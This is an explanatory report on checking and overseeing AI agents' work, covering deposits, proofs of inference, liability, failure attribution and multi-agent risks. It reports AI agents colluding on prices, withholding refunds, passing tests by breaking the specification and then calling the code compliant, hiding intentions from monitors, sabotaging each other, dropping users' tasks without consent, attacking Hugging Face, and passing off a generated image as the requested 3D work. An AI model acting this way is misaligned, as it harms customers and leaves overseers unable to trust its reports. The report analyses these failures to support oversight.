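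*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing the jackpots with proof that each participant ran the computation independently. Each participant saves a snapshot of the computation at every step, mixes in a private secret, and publishes a short digest of all the snapshots. It must then reveal one snapshot, chosen at random. A participant that had copied another's answer would have no snapshots to reveal. This method suits computations with fixed steps. For a model reviewing a billing file, it could show that the model ran but not that the review was thorough.

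### Deposits and challenges

A system can also require a deposit, as in *A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025). The solver posts the deposit before starting, anyone may challenge the result, and the solver loses the deposit if a challenge succeeds. The expected loss from submitting a wrong result is the deposit times the chance of a successful challenge. A verifier, which also has a deposit at risk, settles disputes. According to the paper, honesty is always the solver's best choice because challengers can profit from a wrong result.

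That conclusion depends on someone checking. The analysis assumes that at least one participant can detect and demonstrate an error at a finite cost, but a potential challenger pays that cost even when there is no error. Suppose a check costs $0.25, finds any error, and earns the challenger the solver's whole $100 deposit. Checking is then profitable only if more than one result in 400 is wrong. If errors are rarer, nobody checks, and solvers can cheat safely until errors become common enough to attract challengers again. A deposit therefore limits the error rate to roughly the cost of a check divided by the deposit, but doesn't reduce it to zero. Similarly, the share of dishonest work in Agarwal and colleagues' equilibrium is the cost of a check divided by the reward for catching dishonest work.

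### What an agent has to lose

Penalties deter only those who want to avoid them. The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale. An earlier version of the article, *Governing AI Agents* (2025), points out that agents don't value money or freedom by default, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison sentence would deter them. Copying makes the problem worse, because deleting one instance leaves the others running and an agent with a bad record can come back under a new name.

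Some agents behave as if they valued money when told to earn it. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had agents run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and told them to maximise profits. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), agents withheld refunds and colluded on prices, though nobody had told them to do such things or forbidden it.

It is less clear whether agents respond to the risk of being caught. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) studied coding agents that could pass tests by breaking the specification. A warning that someone would review the work deterred one of the models in the registered experiment, while one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in every model. Stating the rule takes little effort, so a principal should try that before designing a system of fines. The agents' own reports were a weak safeguard, since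 22% described rule-breaking code as compliant.

An agent that owns nothing can be penalised with a lower reward in training. Agarwal and colleagues say that an agent has an "incentive" only in the sense that training makes a behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't have to want or fear anything. The penalty also affects every later copy of the trained model. But only someone who can train the model can impose it, and the freight company usually can't. The penalty may also backfire. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites research in which training a model against a monitor taught it to hide its intentions.

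A principal can instead take away an agent's access. *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) gives an example in which the principal reviews work in blocks of n signals and restricts the agent if any signal looks bad. Each signal has a 40% chance of exposing a certain kind of cheating. The threat deters cheating if:

gain ≤ δⁿ × (1 − 0.6ⁿ) × loss from the restriction

δ (delta) is how much the agent values the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.95, a review after one signal deters gains of up to 38% of the loss, and a review after five deters gains of up to 71%. Waiting longer than that reduces the deterrent, because the extra evidence no longer makes up for the delay.

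*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes a system of this kind, in which an agent's budget, tenure and authority rise or fall with its audited record. The software shows the agent its current standing and enforces the limits directly, so a demoted agent can do less damage even if it is indifferent to the demotion.

Reputation and deposits work best when they apply to the operator, because the operator owns property and chooses the agent's model, instructions and budget. A checking service that loses its reputation loses future customers, unless it can reopen under another name. A deposit works even for a new operator, but it has to grow with the number of jobs in progress. An operator running 1,000 copies of an agent could gain $2,000 by cheating on 1,000 jobs at once, and a single $50 deposit would hardly deter it. Tying penalties to the operator also raises the question of who is legally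 liable when an agent's work causes harm.

### Four ways to show what ran

The operator of a checking service can cheat without the agent's involvement, for example by charging for a leading model and running a cheaper one, shortening the model's reasoning, or returning an old answer to a similar request. Liang Song lists these and other money-saving substitutions in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) and notes that infrequent ones can't be detected from the visible text. A customer has four main ways to find out what was actually run.

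Someone else can check a run by repeating it with the same model and input and comparing the results. This requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which customers of a closed model don't have. The results may also differ slightly when both sides are honest, because computers round intermediate values and different hardware or software may add them in a different order. One changed token can then change every token after it. *TOPLOC* tolerates such differences by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's internal values. The fingerprints take 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and checking them is much faster than the original run. In its tests, *TOPLOC* detected every altered model, prompt and number format without a false alarm.

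**Refereed delegation**, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum described in 2011, uses several servers, at least one of which must be honest. Each server runs the whole computation. If their answers agree, the customer accepts. Otherwise a referee finds the first step at which they differ, using the same repeated halving that a debate can use, and carries out that step itself. With two servers, the main extra cost is a second full run, so a $0.25 check would cost about $0.50.

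*Verde* (2025) adapts this to machine learning and supplies software that makes honest servers produce identical results. It leaves open how to pay the servers and warns that they may collude or share a fault, for instance because they use the same data centre.

The operator publishes a digest of the model's weights, called a commitment, and attaches to each answer a cryptographic proof that this model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights, and a zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing about them. Producing the proofs takes a lot of computation, but it has quickly become faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from a 400-billion-parameter model. FlashProve, a prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, takes about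 nine seconds per 1,000 tokens on the same model.

In *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), producing a proof for a 32-billion-parameter open model takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. The proof is 135 mebibytes, and one processor core checks it in 19 seconds. Sable replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic so that the computation is exactly repeatable. The changed model's top-ranked next token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so an operator that used them with a closed model would reveal the model's weights after about 20,000 proofs.

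FlashProve does hide the weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it takes 72 to 94 times the processor time of ordinary use. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, and Solberg notes that under its default settings a proof covers only one generated token. *Maverick* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove that one token.

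At Sable's rate, proving one of the freight company's 42,000-token checks would cost at least $0.66, more than twice the price of the check. The company could instead have the service commit to all 40 runs and then demand proofs of two chosen at random, for about $1.31. A valid proof can't come from the wrong model, so a substitution in either of those two runs would almost certainly be detected. With a $50 penalty, this would deter any substitution that saves less than $2.50 a file.

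Methods that need less computation apply the same idea within a single run. *FlashProve-Next* proves randomly chosen pieces of the computation. If half the pieces are bad, ten samples miss them all about once in 1,000 attempts. Song uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, because a dishonest operator could retry in private until it passed. Under the default settings, the operator can still skip just under half the computation on every response. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes more than six times as many samples.

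*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) records the whole run but reveals only one path through the network. This takes milliseconds, while zkLLM, an older system, takes 388 seconds to prove the entire run of a 7-billion-parameter model. In *Maverick*, the server does the model's large multiplications and the customer checks the results as they arrive, without a proof. The customer uses 3.3 gigabytes of stored data instead of the model's 400 gigabytes. This adds no work for the server, but the customer's computer has to take part in the whole run.

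**Secure hardware.** Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program they loaded, so checking doesn't require a second run. The customer has to trust the manufacturer's keys and software, and trust that the chip resists physical leaks of information. Song adds that the method ties a service to particular processors and doesn't extend to some of the specialised chips that large providers use.

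| Method | What the customer relies on | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the run | Access to the weights and the full input | Up to one run for each run checked |
| Refereed delegation | At least one honest server | One or more full runs |
| Proof of the whole run | Cryptographic assumptions | 41 to 50 times the run (Solberg), 72 to 94 times (FlashProve) |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer | No second run |

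### A valid proof of a wrong verdict

All four methods show which program ran on which input, but not whether its answer is right. If a model misses 20% of wrong files, proving that it ran doesn't lower that rate. A proof would also be valid if the model's instructions told it to approve everything, so the operator has to commit to the instructions as well as the weights.

The input may also be false. An agent's verdict often rests on results from outside tools, and *FlashProve-Next* explicitly doesn't cover whether those results are true. If someone gave the checking agent an invented test report, a proof would still confirm that the right model had read it. *FlashProve-Next* also doesn't protect against a model that chooses to reason less than it could.

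These methods are most useful when someone has already measured the checker's error rates and wants to confirm that the same checker is still in use. They can't improve a poor checker. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* describes two small OpenAI models that accepted all 24 altered files of network evidence after assessing each file three times. Each of those assessments could have come with a valid proof.

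## Who answers for the result, and what people can still oversee

When a checking agent approves a faulty billing file for a freight company, someone has to refund the customers who receive wrong bills. A cryptographic proof can show which model approved the file, but not who owes the money. If the freight company hires one operator for the whole job, their contract can settle who pays in advance. This is harder when the operator's agent passes part of the job to another company's agent, because the freight company has no contract with that company and may not know it exists.

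### A chain of three agents

Suppose the freight company's orchestrator, agent A, hires agent B from a software contractor to translate ten of the 40 files. B translates six and passes the four that calculate customs duties to agent C, which a third company runs.

A can directly check what it receives by compiling all ten files and comparing the bills that the old and new programs produce for past invoices. It can't see how C produced its four files, what C tested, or whether C passed some of the work to another agent. Tomašev and colleagues note that B may not want to reveal its supplier to its client.

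For everything else, A relies on B's attestation, which is a signed report on C's work. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, B reports a quality score of 0.87 and says the subtask took five hours of processor time. A can learn little from the score without knowing what B measured and how often B's checks are wrong, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest having a trusted third party certify B's checking process.

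Suppose C gets 20% of its files wrong, and B passes all the correct files and 30% of the wrong ones. About 7% of the files B passes are then wrong. If A's own tests catch half of those, 3.6% of the files A keeps are wrong.

An attestation can also be true and still mislead A. If the freight company wants duties calculated to the cent, but B tells C to round them to the dollar, C can follow B's instructions exactly and B can honestly attest that C did. Longer chains make this more likely. If each handover preserves the meaning of an instruction 95% of the time, three handovers preserve it 86% of the time, and ten only 60%. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to question ambiguous requests instead of passing them on. A could also require B to send the original specification to C, so that C can notice the conflict.

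### How liability passes back

Liability passes back through the contracts. If one of C's files miscalculates duties, A holds B liable for the loss, and B can't escape by blaming a subcontractor. B then claims from C. In practice these claims are between the companies that run the agents, since agents have no legal personhood of their own, as Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*

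How much each company recovers depends on its contract and on what the other side can pay. Suppose the error costs the freight company $10,000. The contractor accepted liability for the whole job, but its own contract caps the third company's liability at a $400 fee. The contractor pays $10,000, recovers $400 and loses $9,600. If the contractor has only $2,000, the freight company bears the other $8,000. A deposit from the contractor would help only if it was large enough and the error was found before the freight company returned it.

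When one company runs all the agents, none of this applies. An orchestrator and its subagents have no contracts with one another, so the company answers to its customers for what each of them does.

In a long chain, the person who started the job can't be expected to audit every agent further down. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. An operator whose agent accepts liability is in effect selling insurance and has to charge for it. If a job has a 1% chance of causing a $10,000 loss, the operator needs at least $100 to cover that risk, but writing C's four files costs only about $15. Many operators would therefore refuse or charge far more than the work costs. Asking a person avoids this problem, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that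 people who receive too many requests start approving them without thinking, so it makes sense to reserve requests for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending the bills.

### Who checks the last checker

B checks C and A checks B, but someone also has to check A. The freight company could hire agent D to check A, but then nobody would check D. Certifying B's checking process has the same problem, because someone has to vouch for the certifier.

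Hiring more checkers doesn't help with mistakes that every checker overlooks. If five of 1,000 files contain such a mistake, all five get through no matter how many checkers the company hires.

A principal therefore has to stop adding checks at some point. One option is to have a person make the final decision. An engineer has the authority to accept the new program on the company's behalf, and may notice things that agents trained on similar material would miss. But the engineer can be wrong, and can't read everything the agents did.

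Checking can also stop at a formal proof. A person still has to confirm that the proven statement expresses what the company wants, but that takes much less reading than reviewing the agents' work.

Physical outcomes don't depend on any agent's opinion. If the new program sends a container to the wrong port, its arrival there shows the error, whatever the checkers concluded. Such evidence often comes too late to prevent the damage, and it reveals some errors more reliably than others. Customers may complain about being overcharged, but they probably won't report being undercharged.

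The last option is to make a particular company or person legally responsible for the work. Because that party pays if the work is wrong, it has a reason to decide how much checking is enough. Legal responsibility doesn't show that the work is right, and it works poorly if the loss could exceed what the responsible party can pay or if money can't repair the harm.

### Finding the agent that failed

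The freight company can claim from the contractor without knowing which agent made the mistake. But the contractor needs to know before it can claim from C's operator, and whoever repairs the program needs to know what went wrong.

Researchers call this problem failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the task as finding the earliest step in a failed run whose error ultimately caused the failure. Agent accuracy is how often a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is how often it identifies the exact step. Finding the step is harder because an agent usually acts many times. If four agents take 25 turns each, a random guess has a 25% chance of picking the right agent and a 1% chance of picking the right step.

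Methods built specifically to trace failures are also less accurate at identifying the step where the error occurred than the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared several on the Who&When benchmark, and the gap was large for all of them. Two methods that model how agents and errors are connected became less accurate at identifying the agent on some longer runs, perhaps because they missed failures that didn't fit their models.

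Whether a nearly correct guess is useful depends on why someone wants the answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) reports a second score for identifying the step, which also counts guesses within a fixed distance of the right one. A guess two steps away may be good enough for an engineer, who can read the surrounding messages. It may be useless in a dispute between companies, because a different company's agent may have been acting at the guessed step.

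A test can also be easier than real use if it gives the method the correct answer to the original task. The freight company has no correct new program to compare with the faulty one. *BLADE* (2026) therefore evaluates methods without reference answers and removes from the records any information that would reveal where researchers planted an error.

Sometimes there is no single right answer about which agent or step caused a failure. In the earlier billing program, one file stores amounts in cents and another reads them as dollars. An engineer could fix it by changing either file, and could reasonably blame the orchestrator for never specifying a unit. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 records of agents' work. The experts disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases,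 often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

Earlier research had found that language models were almost no better than chance at identifying the failing step. In and colleagues argue that much of this poor performance came from marking every answer against one expert's choice. When they asked models several times and compared the answers with all the experts' views, the models identified many of the same causes and gave similar reasons. This helps with repairs, because an engineer can start with the steps that most experts or models identify. It helps less with liability, because applying a contract usually requires one answer, and if three parties are plausibly at fault, each has a defence.

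Some failures don't appear in any one agent's log. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) criticises methods that examine agents one at a time, because they miss contradictions between steps and failures of coordination. Its method starts with a list of possible errors and compares each with the record of the whole run. It labels each error as supported, contradicted or unclear, and looks for a responsible agent only for supported errors. On two benchmarks it outperformed earlier methods. But it needs the whole record, and in the chain from A to C, each company may hold only its own part.

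### Identity and delegation records

The log entry "agent B approved this file" is weak evidence if anyone could have written it, or if B is one of a thousand identical copies. Ramil and colleagues propose giving each agent an identity made up of a fingerprint of its model, a record of how it normally behaves, a cryptographic key for signing its actions, and a delegation record that links it to a responsible person.

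The delegation record helps the most in deciding who is liable. It could show that an engineer authorised A to spend $200 by Friday, that A authorised B to read ten files, and that B authorised C to read four. Tomašev and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only the permissions that the next one needs. The record would then show whether C read a fifth file without permission, or read one of its four after its authority expired on Friday. The engineer also can't later deny starting the job.

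Most existing identity schemes can't prove which model is running. Ramil and colleagues describe how an operator could register a valid identity, build a good reputation with one model, then secretly switch to another. One earlier scheme stores the model's fingerprint, but relies on an outside party's assurance that it is accurate. SPIFFE, an industry standard for identifying software in data centres, shows which machine or program is running but not which model.

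Ramil and colleagues would detect a swap by comparing the agent's behaviour with its record. This could miss a cheaper model that performs equally well on whatever the record measures but overlooks more rounding errors. The proofs of inference described in the previous section test directly for a swap but need much more computation. Even complete records show only who authorised the work and who did it, so someone still has to determine whether the work was right.

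### Review that comes late

A person is often the last check, so it matters what people review. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined this for laboratories whose AI agents write in-house code. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the nonprofit SaferAI and elsewhere, applied methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents.

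At that company, a person reviews an agent's code before it enters the main codebase, and after the agent's session ends, a separate system checks what it did. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI uses an AI model to review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes. By then, a reviewer may already have accepted the code. At the peak rate of the Bun rewrite, agents would write about 39,000 lines in those 30 minutes.

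The delay matters little if the company can undo a change, but it matters a lot if the agent has deleted the only copy of a database. Carlucci and colleagues describe a case in which an order to stop an agent is correct but arrives after the agent has done the damage. In such a case, the design is too slow even though every part worked as intended.

People may also see little of what an AI monitor checks, even when its coverage is high. According to Help Net Security, people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week. Automated filters choose which cases reach them, so the reviewers can correct false alarms but can't find violations that the filters missed. If they also read a few randomly chosen sessions, they could estimate how many violations the filters miss.

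### Reviewers who read the agent's explanation

An agent usually submits its code with an explanation of what it changed and why. Carlucci and colleagues argue that a person who reads the explanation before or alongside the code tends to confirm what the agent says it intended instead of judging the code independently. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time. Krishnan similarly found that auditing agents sometimes withdrew valid objections after hearing the other side's reasons. As with those agents, it may help if the reviewer records a verdict on the code before reading the explanation.

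Their other concerns develop more slowly. Exceptions to permission rules accumulate, staff delete alerts that have never caught anything, and the amount of code grows while the number of reviewers stays the same. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them weaken oversight, and they can weaken several safeguards at once. A new model can also make a monitor outdated overnight. As agents write more of the tests, the agents' blind spots become part of the standard reviewers use to judge later work.

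Carlucci and colleagues didn't observe any laboratory at work, so they can't say how often these problems occur. Their methods also assume that nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards, which could make the results too optimistic. They recommend that laboratories track figures such as the time between an alert and an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions. Tracking these would let laboratories notice weakening oversight before an accident happens.

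### A right number from the wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, draws on direct observation of a computational biology laboratory that tests agents such as Claude Code and Codex on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those results across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

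By chance, that fly moved at nearly the average speed, so the agent's answer was within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had done the work. With a different set of flies, the same method could have given a badly wrong answer.

Finding such shortcuts takes a lot of reading. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to find the two US presidential birth cities farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading for one simple question. The freight company's subagents would write about 1.2 million tokens, or roughly 900,000 words, to translate 40 files. An engineer would need more than 60 hours to read it all once.

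A well-chosen sign can be more useful than a full log. In another task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should move in opposite directions. If they didn't, the researcher could see at a glance that something earlier in the analysis was wrong. But the plot would still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, which can easily happen when data moves between programming languages, because some count from zero and others from one. Such a sign is valuable because someone who knows the work chose it, but it reveals only the errors that person had in mind.

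Passi and Singh studied one laboratory in depth. Its staff were testing agents, so they probably examined the agents' work more closely than most users would. Passi and Singh also warn that more reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people stop checking when they rarely find problems.

### Responsibility without control

A company can name a person as responsible for an agent without giving that person the means to prevent a failure. Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position, who takes the blame for decisions made elsewhere. An engineer with one afternoon to approve all 40 files would be an example.

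To avoid this, they recommend that companies decide in advance who may stop an agent, withdraw its access, inspect its records or demand that it repeat the work. Companies also have to give those people enough time and training. A company that buys an agent from a supplier should make access to the relevant logs a condition of the purchase, because the supplier may have little reason to share them after something goes wrong.

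People can't examine everything with equal care. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, recommend monitoring agents according to the harm they could do. An agent that checks loan applications needs more attention than one that summarises meetings. They point to a system at Anthropic that runs a light check on all traffic and uses analysis that takes more computation only on whatever looks risky. This cut the extra computation from 23% to about 1%, but anything the light check wrongly passes never gets the closer analysis.

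Companies increasingly use AI for this first reading and for investigations afterwards. OpenAI is using it to help search 50 petabytes of data in a review of recent incidents involving its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to The Indian Express. A separate inquiry examined an incident in July 2026. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. There was too much for people to review unaided, so the investigators relied on AI to read the records. Hjalmar Wijk, chief scientist of the research nonprofit METR, said that this analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' own reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short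 leash*.

### When every agent passes and the group fails

Suppose a system can handle 1,000 requests a minute, and each of 100 agents may send up to 100 a minute. An inspector who checks the agents one by one finds that each obeys its limit, but together they can send ten times as many requests as the system can handle. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) makes the general point that a group may lack a safety property that all its members have, and may have dangerous abilities that none of them has alone.

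Corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown, is one such property. Anderson cites research showing that agents can be corrigible individually but not as a group. Suppose one agent shuts down whenever a person tells it to, and another restarts any service that stops. Each obeys an order to shut down, but if a person stops only the first, the second will restart it.

In one example from Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had information of its own that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups built on the other models only 17% to 36%. The agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way once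 the others seemed to agree. Testing each agent by itself would have missed this problem.

Agents can also get in one another's way by following reasonable instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different language, without telling any copy about the others. The copies assumed someone was deliberately obstructing them and began sabotaging one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the conflict by holding a contest between the languages, and the losers gave up their users' tasks without any user agreeing to this.

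In a pricing experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's public prices to the penny. Matching a competitor's price is normal for a single seller, so an inspector would have to compare the sellers to see that competition had disappeared. The experiment shows how agents can use a shared channel against their customers, although Anthropic suggests that a shared forum could also help agents agree on rules for using scarce resources.

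### One failure or forty

Copies of the same model tend to make the same choices, so their failures are more likely to coincide. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a piece of their work the same name. That was harmless, but it would be more serious if they all took the same risk.

Suppose each of 40 agents has a 1% chance of doing something harmful in a given week. If their failures are independent, about one week in three will include at least one failure, and a week with ten or more is extremely unlikely. If the same unusual message triggers all 40, they all fail together in one week out of 100 and none fail in the other 99. Someone who tests one agent would measure a 1% failure rate in both cases. Anderson worries about this pattern even in agents that have no lasting harmful goal, because something in a shared environment could affect all of them at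 once. Anderson therefore recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family.

Monitoring each agent separately also fails when someone divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a hacking group had done this with Claude. A monitor has to examine the parts together to detect this kind of misuse.

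Testing the whole group is better than testing its members separately, but the result may not hold for a larger group. In Anthropic's software experiments, increasing a team from 10 agents to 80 reduced the share of changes that made it into the finished program, steeply for some models. Anderson found few tests of groups in the documents that developers publish with new models. A company that plans to run 80 agents should therefore test 80 together, and build limits on shared resources into the software instead of relying on each agent to restrain itself.

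Training agents to behave better in groups involves trade-offs, since agents that learn to cooperate may also collude. Anderson reports that Claude began to lie and form cartels in a simulated market after Anthropic trained it to resist hostile agents and run businesses. According to Anderson, the behavior stopped when Anthropic removed that training from a later model.

Oversight is harder still when the agents belong to different companies. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that no single company may be able to see everything that happens when its agents negotiate or share tasks with another company's. In the freight company's chain, A's operator could see everything A did and still not know that B and C were undoing each other's changes.

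### What the law requires

Existing law covers only part of this. California's SB 53 applies to companies that develop the most advanced models, not to every business that uses an agent. According to Carlucci and colleagues, these developers must publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risk. They must also assess such risks from their own internal use of models and send the state summaries, normally every quarter. The freight company's wrong bills would fall far short of the statute's threshold for catastrophic risk, which is a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

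Even for laboratories, the public record doesn't always show who is responsible for what. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person or team responsible for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, or for pausing or restricting a model. They found a named role that could approve a temporary deployment before an audit was finished, but none that could reverse it. Companies may have assigned these jobs without disclosing it, but outsiders can't check.

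The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating deployers, its term for organisations that use AI systems in their work. Srikumar and Nguyen note that it requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can "effectively" oversee them. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must keep any system logs they control for at least six months. The oversight requirement addresses some of Passi and Singh's concerns, since a deployer could not meet it by naming someone who lacks the authority to intervene.

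These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that translates billing software would probably not count as high-risk.

In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. The bill is aimed at the models themselves, so it wouldn't settle who pays for a billing error.

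For now, the freight company has to settle most of these questions in its contract with the contractor. That contract can make the contractor liable for C's work, require it to disclose any further delegation, and give the freight company access to the logs of every agent in the chain. The company also has to name an engineer who can stop the job and give that engineer enough time to find out whether it should be stopped.

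## Whether the cost of checking limits the value of agents' work

If the freight company gives its engineer enough time to check the new billing program, it has to pay for that time. The agents cost $160 for writing and reviewing 40 files. At $100 an hour, an engineer would double that cost by checking for an hour and 36 minutes. The company's gain from the job therefore depends on the price of the agents, how often they are wrong, how much a mistake costs and how much it costs to find one.

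### Revenue, savings and value to the user

People often mix up revenue, savings and value to the user when they describe what agents are worth. Revenue is what customers pay for the work. A saving is what the principal would otherwise have spent on the same work. Value to the user is what the result is worth to whoever receives it, regardless of what they paid.

Suppose a contractor charges a freight company $300 to have agents translate its billing program. Running the agents costs the contractor $160, the new program is worth $400 to the company, and engineers would have charged $6,000. The contractor makes a profit of $140, and the company is $100 better off. Nobody has saved $6,000, because the company would never have paid that much for a program worth $400. The engineers' price is therefore a poor measure of the agents' value, and Sumner's comparison of the Bun rewrite with a year's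 work by three engineers has the same weakness.

Agents can also earn revenue from work that is worth very little. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. Even the $0.25 check used earlier would cost more than twice that, so the operator has no commercial reason to find out whether the posts are true, and readers who believe a false one bear the loss.

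### The net value of a task

Net value counts the gains and losses to everyone affected. For an average task, it is:

(share of outputs that are right and accepted × worth of a right output) − (share that are wrong and accepted × loss from a wrong output) − compute − checking

Suppose a right output is worth $100, accepting a wrong one costs $400, compute costs $5 and a check costs $10. The agent is right 80% of the time. The checker passes 95% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, or 60% of wrong ones if it shares many of the agent's errors. Rejected outputs are worth nothing.

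| Average per task | No check | Checker passes 30% of wrong outputs | Checker passes 60% of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of right accepted outputs | $80 | $76 | $76 |
| Loss from wrong accepted outputs | $80 | $24 | $48 |
| Compute | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Checking | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| **Net value** | **−$5** | **$37** | **$13** |

Checking turns a $5 loss into a gain, but shared errors remove about two thirds of that gain. Even the worse checker is worth its price, because it leaves a gain of $13, which is $18 better than not checking.

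With the better checker, net value reaches zero when a check costs $47, or about 28 minutes of the engineer's time. If the engineer never made a mistake, the limit would be $75, or 45 minutes. A task that takes longer than that to review isn't worth giving to this agent, however little its compute costs.

A more accurate agent needs less checking. With these figures, unchecked work has a positive net value when the agent is right more than 81% of the time, and above about 95% the check costs more than it saves. If a wrong output costs $4,000 instead of $400, the check remains worthwhile until the agent is right about 99.5% of the time. A principal therefore needs evidence about both the agent's accuracy and the size of the loss to judge the value of checking.

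### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients have paid for. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it contains 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. The projects include product models, architectural plans, animations, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with the one a professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

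The best agent scored 2.5% when the index first appeared. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores for three 2026 models: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Each agent worked on a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which would probably score higher.

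These rates don't yet show that the work would be profitable. The projects were worth $600 on average, so Fable 5 would earn about $95 per attempt if clients paid only for acceptable results and success didn't depend on a project's price. It could spend up to $150 on each project. The Center for AI Safety set that limit high enough that few projects would reach it, so the average cost was lower, but the agent could still have lost money before anyone paid for checking. A client would also have to examine about six results to find an acceptable one. An agent that took only the kinds of projects it does well would earn more and waste less of its clients' time.

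Replacing the human evaluators with an agent didn't work. The Center for AI Safety built a judge that opened both results in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the agent's result. The researchers adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate, about 3%. But it accepted more than twice as many of newer models' results as people did: 17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8. So people accepted at most 35% of the GPT-5.5 results that the judge accepted.

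In one project, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and misshapen, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. To notice the substitution, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software. The judge did rank the AI models in nearly the right order, so it could help developers see which one is better, but a client who relied on it would buy a lot of bad work.

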